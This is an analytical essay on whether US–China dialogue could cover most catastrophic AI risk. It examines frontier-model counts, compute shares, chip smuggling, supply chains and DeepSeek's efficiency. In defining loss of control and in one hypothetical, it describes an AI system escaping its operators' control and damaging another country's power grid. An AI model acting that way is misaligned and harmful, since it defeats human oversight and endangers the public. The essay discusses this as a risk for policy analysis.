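# Do US–China talks cover most AI risk? The argument from two countries' dominance of frontier AI

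## The argument, step by step

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability so far. The two countries also hold most of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. If nearly all of the dangerous technology is under two governments, it seems to follow that an understanding between them should deal with most of the danger.

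Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, and it has three parts. Misuse is people doing harm with AI on purpose, such as a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. The third part is conflict between states, in which AI can be a weapon, a prize or a source of miscalculation. A bilateral channel is any standing means for the American and Chinese governments alone to exchange warnings, hold talks or make agreements on AI. Third states are all other countries. Coverage is the share of catastrophic AI risk that the two governments could reduce by acting on what they agree with each other. The argument from dominance is an argument that coverage is high.

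*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) gave an early and fairly complete version of the argument. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, started from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had a duopoly in nuclear weapons, so both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. They also described their safeguards to each other, because a bomb stolen in one country could go off in the other. Their shared interest led to the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, under which 186 countries have promised not to develop nuclear arsenals. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison saw "just two AI superpowers", the only countries with the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They urged President Biden and President Xi to start talking that November.

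### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. American and Chinese firms build nearly all frontier models.
2. The two countries control most of the world's compute.
3. Most catastrophic AI risk comes from frontier models or from large amounts of compute.
4. Each government can bind the actors under it: the developers, cloud companies and users in its jurisdiction, and its own armed forces.
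5. So a bilateral channel covers most catastrophic AI risk.

Premises 1 and 2 hold on the usual counts. Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, told Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that the American side had about 75% of high-end AI compute and the Chinese side about 15%. The American share includes data centres abroad that American cloud companies run. Two months later, in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Kahl gave American firms roughly 70% and Chinese firms around 10%. Analysts often add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Whether the combined share is 90% or 80%, it satisfies a premise that only needs "most". But some of that compute is in third countries, which matters for premise 4 because that premise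 is about jurisdiction.

The usual measure for models is the capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. Kahl estimated in late 2025 that China was probably six months behind. Dan Wang, writing a year later in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it six to nine months behind, with about a seventh of America's compute. A follower that close is hard to leave out of any arrangement. But its closeness may also be a problem for the argument, because whatever lets a country with a seventh of the compute follow within a year might let others follow somewhat later. One route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Another is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them.

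Premise 3 gets less attention than the market shares, but the argument depends on it more. Regulators in several countries act as if it were true. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all use a similar amount of training compute to identify the most powerful systems, roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The article also lists four dangers on which governments are converging: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. The last is loss of control. The other three are mostly misuse, although a cyberattack that probes a nuclear command system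 also belongs under conflict.

A compute threshold covers the model in which a dangerous ability first appears, but it does much less about models that reach the same ability with less compute a year or two later. The GCSP article itself makes the threshold conditional on regular review as algorithms improve. The gap in coverage may be tolerable for loss of control, if the main worry is the most capable systems, but it is serious for misuse, because someone who wants to build a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough for the job.

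Conflict is a bilateral matter because the two governments would be fighting each other. Their share of the world's chips has little to do with it, so premise 3 hardly matters here. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes one path to war, in which Beijing comes to believe that American companies, using chips made in Taiwan, are close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and takes action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. Kahl's greatest fear about the two countries is also a miscalculation, probably over Taiwan, though he told Chivvis he could argue either way on whether AI makes it more likely.

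Premise 4 is the weakest. It concerns what the two governments can do, which differs from what they now do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP notes that the order pointedly rejects mandatory licensing. California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents, but those are state laws and they concern reporting. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, has a framework that calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release, and the national standards also favour such tests. An American president who promised Beijing that no American firm would release an untested model would need new law to keep the promise.

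Compliance with an agreement would also be hard to verify. Kahl contrasts counting bombers on a runway with verifying compliance for a technology "laced into everything". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes the same comparison with missiles and algorithms, and adds that inspectors can distinguish peaceful from military use tolerably well for nuclear power, but a single AI model can serve both purposes. Kissinger and Allison acknowledged much of this in 2023: private companies lead the technology, its products are hard to count, and it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades. More recently, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote with Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen in Foreign Affairs about two "AI empires", in an essay that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They think limits on models that cross set thresholds for cyberattack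 or biological design could ease the rivalry, but they expect supervision to be difficult.

### Worth holding, necessary, sufficient

People who cite US and Chinese dominance of frontier AI may be defending any of three claims: that talks between the two countries are worth holding, that the talks are necessary, or that they are sufficient, meaning they would cover most of the risk without anyone else. These claims need very different support, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from proving the first and then relying on the third.

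| Claim about talks | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Worth holding | Some danger that both countries share, and enough of premise 4 for each to do something about it. Premises 1 and 2 can be false. |
| Necessary | Premise 3, some of premise 4, and a large share of models or compute in *each* country. Also, that neither can protect itself alone. |
| Sufficient | All four premises at close to full strength, and an agreement that both sides keep. |

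The case for holding talks depends little on market share. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* bases it on the fact that catastrophic risks threaten people everywhere, and argues that Washington can cooperate on them while competing as hard as before. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* appeals to a shared instinct for self-preservation. Neither argument would change if the two countries built only a third of all frontier models.

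Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the most developed version of the argument. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026), written on the eve of the May summit in Beijing, begins with the failure of the first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted relief from export controls, the legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related technology abroad. Singer thinks 2026 is different because China has begun to take extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own evaluations for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's.

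Singer proposes a narrow exchange in which the two sides would compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its public release. They would not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge. Singer rejects a trade of chips for safety promises, and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. Kahl similarly proposes picking a handful of foreseeable catastrophes and starting talks on those, as Washington and Moscow did on smallpox and non-proliferation at the height of the Cold War. He acknowledges that this would be difficult because, in his account, Beijing tends to treat a dialogue as a favour to the Americans and asks for something in return.

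NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects even this modest claim. It argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. By its account, American firms would obey the rules because American courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms did not. This is a strong objection to any limit that would make China lose an advantage by complying, but it has much less force against steps that each side would want to take anyway. Kahl points out that the Party is "obsessed with control" and has no interest in terrorists getting better weapons or in AI running amok. A government can act on those concerns even if it is not trustworthy.

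Necessity is a stronger claim, and it depends on each country's own share. A pair's combined share shows how much an agreement between them would leave uncovered. Suppose five countries each built a fifth of all frontier models. An agreement that left out any one of them would have a large gap, so each would be necessary, but no two would be anywhere near enough. China's share of compute is small compared with America's, but its models are only months behind, which is enough to make it hard to leave out.

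The Cairo Review essay argues that without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, nobody can set up guardrails that the whole world accepts. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in a column on interest.co.nz, starts from the AI race. He argues that if China can eventually copy or steal every American breakthrough, the United States cannot stay safe just by staying ahead, and lasting safety will take some international cooperation. Both arguments seem sound, but they establish only that China has to take part in talks. That would be equally true of talks among thirty countries, so neither argument singles out talks between two.

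It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that the two countries are enough. The columnist Douthat comes close when he says "there are really only two countries that matter for the A.I. future", but he was opening an interview about the AI race, and the remark concerns influence more than risk. The writers with worked-out positions all stop short of that claim. Singer says explicitly that the two countries cannot make AI safe on their own. His example is the physical security of biological laboratories, which has to improve in every country that has them, whoever builds the models. He sees the two powers' job as laying the foundation for a global conversation. Kissinger and Allison emphasize the superpowers, but they expected that a global AI order would be needed in the longer run, with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. The New York Times' *The one danger that should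 unite the US and China* has the two agree first, then extend their rules to countries willing to follow them and restrict access for the rest. These are all arguments for starting with two countries, since a plan to bring in the others later would be pointless if the first two were enough.

Other critics object to the two-country picture itself. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, reviewing the literature on an American–Chinese "AI cold war", conclude that the binary framing "misrepresents the global distribution of AI capabilities", and they want more research on what third parties do, including countries of the Global South. This objection is weak against premises 1 and 2, since the counts of frontier models and chips are as lopsided as the framing implies. The objection is stronger if AI capability also includes adapting models and putting them to work. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China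 Binary*, finds that countries in the Global South are gaining new choices as India and the Gulf states expand what they offer alongside China. This affects where people use AI, and therefore where misuse can start.

Aditya Vashistha of Cornell, in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), accepts the concentration but objects to it because billions of people live with a technology over which they have little say. The essay relies on the same sort of numbers as the argument for a bilateral channel. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), it cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States received about 72% of new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10% and everyone else 18%. So one can accept premises 1 and 2 and still think a two-power arrangement illegitimate. Steinbock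 (2026), in *Global AI Race and Existential Risks*, calls for multipolar cooperation instead. Legitimacy is a separate question from coverage, but it bears on coverage when an agreement depends on other states' cooperation.

Kahl, who sits between the camps, is sure that there are two AI superpowers but denies that they are running one race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five, including the races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. The United States leads at the frontier and in compute. China is far ahead in putting AI into robots and factories, and may do better at spreading cheap, good-enough systems abroad. Kahl expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas. This matters for the argument about coverage because a share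 measured at the frontier does not carry over to the places where people use AI, and a good deal of the harm would happen in those places.

### A coverage sum

A small calculation shows how far apart a share of models and a share of risk can be. For each class of risk, multiply three numbers, then add up the results:

coverage = sum of (weight of the risk) × (share starting with actors under the two governments) × (share of that which they could prevent)

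The weights are the fractions of all catastrophic AI risk that belong to each class, and they add up to 1. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own. Loss of control gets a starting share of 0.95 because it begins with whoever builds and runs the most capable systems. Conflict gets 0.9 because the most feared war is between these two powers, though other states can also fight with AI. Misuse gets only 0.5 because people anywhere can misuse a model.

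| Class of risk | Weight | Starting share | Coverage if all of it is preventable | Coverage if half is preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Loss of control | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Conflict | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.76 | 0.38 |

So if the two countries have a 95% share of frontier models and their governments prevent all the risk within their reach, coverage is 76%, the highest it can be. If they can prevent only half of that risk, coverage falls to 38%, well short of "most". To cover more than half of all AI risk, they would have to prevent about two thirds of the risk within their reach (0.5 divided by 0.76).

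One could object that the misuse figure is too low. A criminal in a third state who uses an American model depends on an American company that can refuse service, so the risk could be counted as starting in the United States. Misuse would then also get 0.95, and the ceiling would rise to 0.94. People who go straight from 95% of models to 95% of risk are probably counting this way. But it works only while the company controls access to the model, which it no longer does once someone has a copy of the weights. Even with the higher ceiling, preventing half of the risk under it gives 0.47.

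Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the last factor, which can't be estimated from figures for chips and models. This factor may also differ among the three classes of risk. In a conflict the two governments are the actors, so they can do a lot by restraining themselves. For example, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear launches. Loss of control is harder to prevent, because a treaty cannot supply a technique for controlling advanced AI if no one has one, and the obvious alternative is to slow down, which Kahl thinks neither side will do. If the two governments could prevent 0.8 of the conflict risk but only 0.4 of the others, coverage would again be about 0.38.

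The sum leaves out any link between the classes of risk, so it probably slightly understates the value of a bilateral channel. An AI system that escaped its operators' control in one country and damaged a power grid in the other might look like an attack for the first few hours. A working hotline between the two governments would do nothing to stop the accident, but it might well prevent retaliation.

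## Who builds frontier models and who holds the chips

The coverage calculation assumed that American and Chinese firms build about 95% of frontier models. The argument also depends on the two countries holding most of the world's compute, a share usually put at 90%. Both figures are roughly right, but they are based on counts of rather different things, and the two countries' share of chips varies considerably with exactly what is measured.

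### Counting models

The standard source for models by country is the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. It lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The full list for the year has 95 models. A model whose authors work in several countries counts once for each country, so the American and Chinese share is at most 80 out of 95, or 84%.

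That is some way short of "nearly all", but "notable" is a much looser category than "frontier". Epoch AI, which keeps the list, picks the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, having historical significance or collecting many citations, without being general-purpose or near the top in overall ability. The University of Illinois has three entries for 2025, as many as Meta. OpenAI has 19 and Anthropic 7, probably more because of how often each company releases models than because of how good the models are.

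Weighting each model by its training compute gives a closer measure of the frontier. Poleg does this with Epoch AI's database in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of the total. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or training times for several of their largest models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from the model's benchmark scores, so the weighting is partly a measure of ability. This matters little for premise 1, since ability is what defines a frontier model.

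South Korea has five entries, the most of any country besides the United States and China, and four of them are from LG AI Research. The count doesn't show whether any of them came near the frontier.

The list by organisation matters more for premise 4, the claim that each government can bind the actors under it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta together have 46 entries, close to the whole American total. The Chinese entries are more spread out. Alibaba has 11, and DeepSeek, Tsinghua University, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai have three or four each. Even so, a regulator in either country could keep track of every organisation on so short a list. Stanford HAI counts the work of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, under Google. Britain has only one entry, so the tally by country probably counts most of that work as American, although the London staff work under British law.

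### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. That compute is Malaysian by location and Chinese by use, and it belongs to whichever company bought the chips. Each published estimate of national compute shares measures only one of location, use and ownership, but people often quote the estimates as if they were interchangeable.

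The world total is uncertain. Stanford HAI put it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. This is probably too low, because its chart shows the world adding 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 and only half a million in the fourth, which looks like missing data. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's roughly 5 million are about a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock nearer 20 million. The totals cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* describes these as the large majority of world capacity, but they exclude any chips from other Chinese designers.

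The newest figures on location, cited in Vashistha's essay, give the United States 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. China's share includes the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimated both shares from customs records and data on Chinese production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this method is feasible because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. The same article gives the United States 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of compute, because Chinese firms depend more on weaker chips.

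Customs records rely on what shippers declare, so a server that goes to Malaysia and then on to China under a false description may still be counted as Malaysia's.

The older figures come from Epoch AI's survey of GPU clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together as one machine. Epoch put the United States at about three quarters of world cluster performance in May 2025 and China at 15%. The survey adds up individual sites found through public sources such as press reports and company announcements, so it misses any site that left no public trace. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a short trade brief, cites Epoch's documentation as estimating that the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese part of the data as a lower bound because little is public about China's computing infrastructure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*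 (2025), the paper behind the survey, acknowledges that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines over the internet.

The survey's shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, add up to the familiar 90%. Kahl gave the same two numbers, but his American share included data centres abroad, whereas the survey sorts clusters by the country they stand in. The same numbers are unlikely to fit both definitions. The customs-based shares add up to 82%. The eight-point difference is not evidence of a decline, because the survey and the customs-based estimate cover different chips in different ways.

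Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes the Chinese figure as about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assigns the estimated sales of each chip to buyers, using company accounts, press reports and analysts' public estimates. The results exclude smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

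The 24% left after subtracting 71% and 5% includes every American owner outside the top five, such as xAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies much of OpenAI's compute. Third states must therefore hold less than 24%, but the published shares don't show how much less. The 18% that the customs count places outside the two countries doesn't measure independence, because American firms run some of those data centres and the new capacity in the Gulf depends on American chips.

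| Estimate | United States | China | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10%, all abroad |
| Location, customs data, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18%, all abroad |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 24%, including other US firms |

Counts of chips by user are harder to find than counts by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, and notes that most frontier developers do not own their chips. This hardly affects the American share, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from other American companies, but it matters for the Chinese share. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent through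 the big American cloud companies, Rhodium Group expect the ratio to peak at seven to one in 2027. With strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, and no more licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, they expect twelve to one. Much of the compute that Chinese developers could use next year therefore depends on American rules, whatever Beijing does.

Washington has started to use that reach. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres abroad, and added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are often diverted to China. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a Chinese company can still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from China. A count by location would include that compute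 in the US total.

The differences hardly matter for premise 2, because every version gives the two countries a large majority, but they slightly affect the coverage sum. If the location of chips were the better guide to where loss of control begins, its starting share would be 0.82 instead of 0.95, and the ceiling on coverage would fall from 0.76 to 0.71. That drop is probably too large, because many of the chips abroad belong to American companies.

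### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, which Epoch AI reached using two methods, is 660,000. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly what xAI owned at the time.

Epoch AI estimates chip diversion from both the export side and the Chinese side. The export-side estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI lowers the alleged total somewhat, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected diversion. The Chinese-side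 estimate multiplies the number of grey-market dealers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. The median is 530,000 for the export side and 700,000 for the Chinese side, and Epoch AI averages the simulated draws to get its published figure.

The detection rate is the weak point in the estimate, and it accounts for most of the width of the final range. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with 25% as the middle guess. Epoch chose these figures using detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud as a guide.

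Trade data are also consistent with chip smuggling into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find a far larger mismatch with Taiwan, where the value of servers China reports receiving is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records where a product was made, Taiwan records where it went next, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. Their price data offer a better clue, since shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is what AI servers cost.

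They also claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Based on Stanford HAI's world totals (17.1 million H100-equivalents drawing 29.6 gigawatts with cooling and networking), that would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude, since newer chips do more work per watt, but the result is well within Epoch AI's range. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, examined six months of government records and considers its own tally almost certainly too low. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That figure is less useful as confirmation because it may well be Epoch AI's estimate, which has a median of 466,000 when counted in chips.

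Adding the median smuggling estimate to the 1.16 million that Epoch AI counts as owned by Chinese companies gives about 1.8 million, which raises China's share of world compute from just over 5% to about 8%. The low and high ends of the range give roughly 7% and 13%. The world total presumably already includes the smuggled chips, under the names of the intermediaries who bought them, so counting them as China's shrinks the remainder held by neither country and slightly strengthens premise 2.

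It is more of a problem for premise 4, because Washington does not know how many chips China has. The total could be between 1.45 million and nearly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and an agreement to cap compute would have to start from a number both sides believed. Beijing does have jurisdiction over the chips in Chinese data centres, however they got there, and reselling them is legal in China.

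### Who makes the chips

American companies design most AI chips, but manufacturing them depends heavily on third countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's and AMD's. It does nearly all of that work in Taiwan, although its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. Chipmakers also rely on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

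China has been trying to build its own supply of AI chips, mainly through Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much less powerful, so Huawei's output in compute is 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Even at the extremes of the estimate, Huawei's figure reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Nvidia also isn't the only American supplier. Shipments of Google's chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year.

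Huawei's main obstacle is memory. If it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it got from its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. After that, the processors become the bottleneck. American export controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Until then, it expects TSMC's best process to fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as the best process at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips.

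These forecasts depend on the controls holding and on Chinese factories improving no faster than Epoch AI expects. Rhodium Group considers a wider range of outcomes. In its scenario of strict controls, the American lead in 2030 is seventeen to one if Chinese production grows slowly and five to one if it grows fast. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it equals about three quarters of all the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

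Huawei's chips count as China's own production, but they have also come partly from the same Taiwanese and Korean factories as Nvidia's. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

### Do the suppliers have a veto?

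Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could disrupt AI development in both countries. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock to the supply of semiconductors. But a state that can cause a disruption may have little freedom to decide who gets chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a company has its headquarters and where production happens. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam hold one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to establish government control.

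TSMC has its headquarters and most of its production in Taiwan, but the US government sets many of the rules about whom it may serve. Chip factories everywhere use American tools and software, and the US claims legal authority over what they make with them. The November 2026 rule used this authority to further restrict Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China require that the sales not reduce the capacity available to American customers. That capacity is mostly in Taiwanese and Korean factories, so the licences in effect give American customers priority there. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

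The Netherlands has a better claim to a veto of its own. ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed it. The government took that position under American pressure, but the licensing decision is Dutch, and a later government could decide differently. Washington could threaten to cut off ASML's supply of American parts, but that would cause a serious quarrel with an ally it can't replace.

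If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow the growth of compute, chip suppliers could not easily stop them. American companies place most of the orders for advanced AI chips, so if the US government can tell Nvidia and Google to order less, it does not need TSMC's consent. The suppliers would matter more if they sold the freed capacity to someone else, such as a chip designer in India or the Gulf. American law could probably block most such sales while the factories still depended on American tools. But Huawei's Ascend 910C suggests that some would get through, since TSMC processors and Korean memory ended up in it when controls were already in force.

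Beijing has no comparable legal hold on these companies, but it can put pressure on them in other ways. China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Beijing can also refuse imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile has about half the computing power that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

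Third-state suppliers therefore seem to act mostly within American policy, with some room to bargain and a good deal of leakage. This leaves premise 2 intact but makes premise 4 lopsided, because the United States holds most of the two governments' combined power over chip production and exercises it through allies. Under a cap on new chips, the United States would make most of the promises, and Taiwanese and Korean factories would carry them out. To check compliance inside the Taiwanese factories, Chinese inspectors would need permission from a government that Beijing does not recognise.

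## DeepSeek: near the frontier with fewer chips

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, has kept its models within months of the best American ones since January 2025, with far fewer chips than its American rivals. If a company can get that close with fewer chips, the concentration of compute in two countries may be a poor guide to who can build dangerous models.

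### From R1 to V4 Pro

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 37 billion, on each token (a word or piece of a word). This makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

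R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues explained in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that they began with an experimental version, trained without human examples of reasoning and rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For R1 itself, they added a few thousand worked examples at the start and further training for general use. The reasoning stage cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

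CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors dumped technology shares that January. Many commentators spoke of a Sputnik moment. American rivals had supposedly spent tens of millions of dollars on each comparable model, and Washington had banned sales of even the H800 to China since 2023. If a company with two thousand second-rate chips could nearly catch up, having more chips no longer seemed to decide who reached the frontier.

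Data from Epoch AI give this reading some support. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. R1 scores 139.3, while Grok 3, which xAI released a month later using nearly 90 times as much training compute, scores 138.7. The comparison favors R1 because it is a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 is not, but that difference seems unlikely to account for the whole gap in compute.

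The cost figure is much weaker evidence, because it covers only one final training run at rental prices. DeepSeek's own report excludes earlier research and experiments, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. V3 also didn't use unusually little compute for its size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate the compute needed from a model's size and data, and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached a similar level to R1 on Epoch AI's index, scoring 139.6, with about a fifth more compute, though it came out seven months later.

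So R1 is good evidence that matching a recent level of ability takes little compute once someone else has reached it. DeepSeek's models also kept improving. By September 2025, its V3.2-Exp model scored 144.7 on the index with roughly the same training compute as R1.

DeepSeek previewed a larger model, V4 Pro, on 24 April 2026. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the main run needed roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10²⁵ operations. That is three times as many as V3 needed, but only about a seventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. At V3's reported efficiency and rental price, the run would take about 8 million H800 hours and cost about $16 million.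 The reinforcement learning afterwards would add to these figures.

DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used to train V4 Pro. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire cites US officials who say the chips were smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. He also notes that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. The shortage evidently limited DeepSeek's ability to sell a strong model widely more than its ability to train one.

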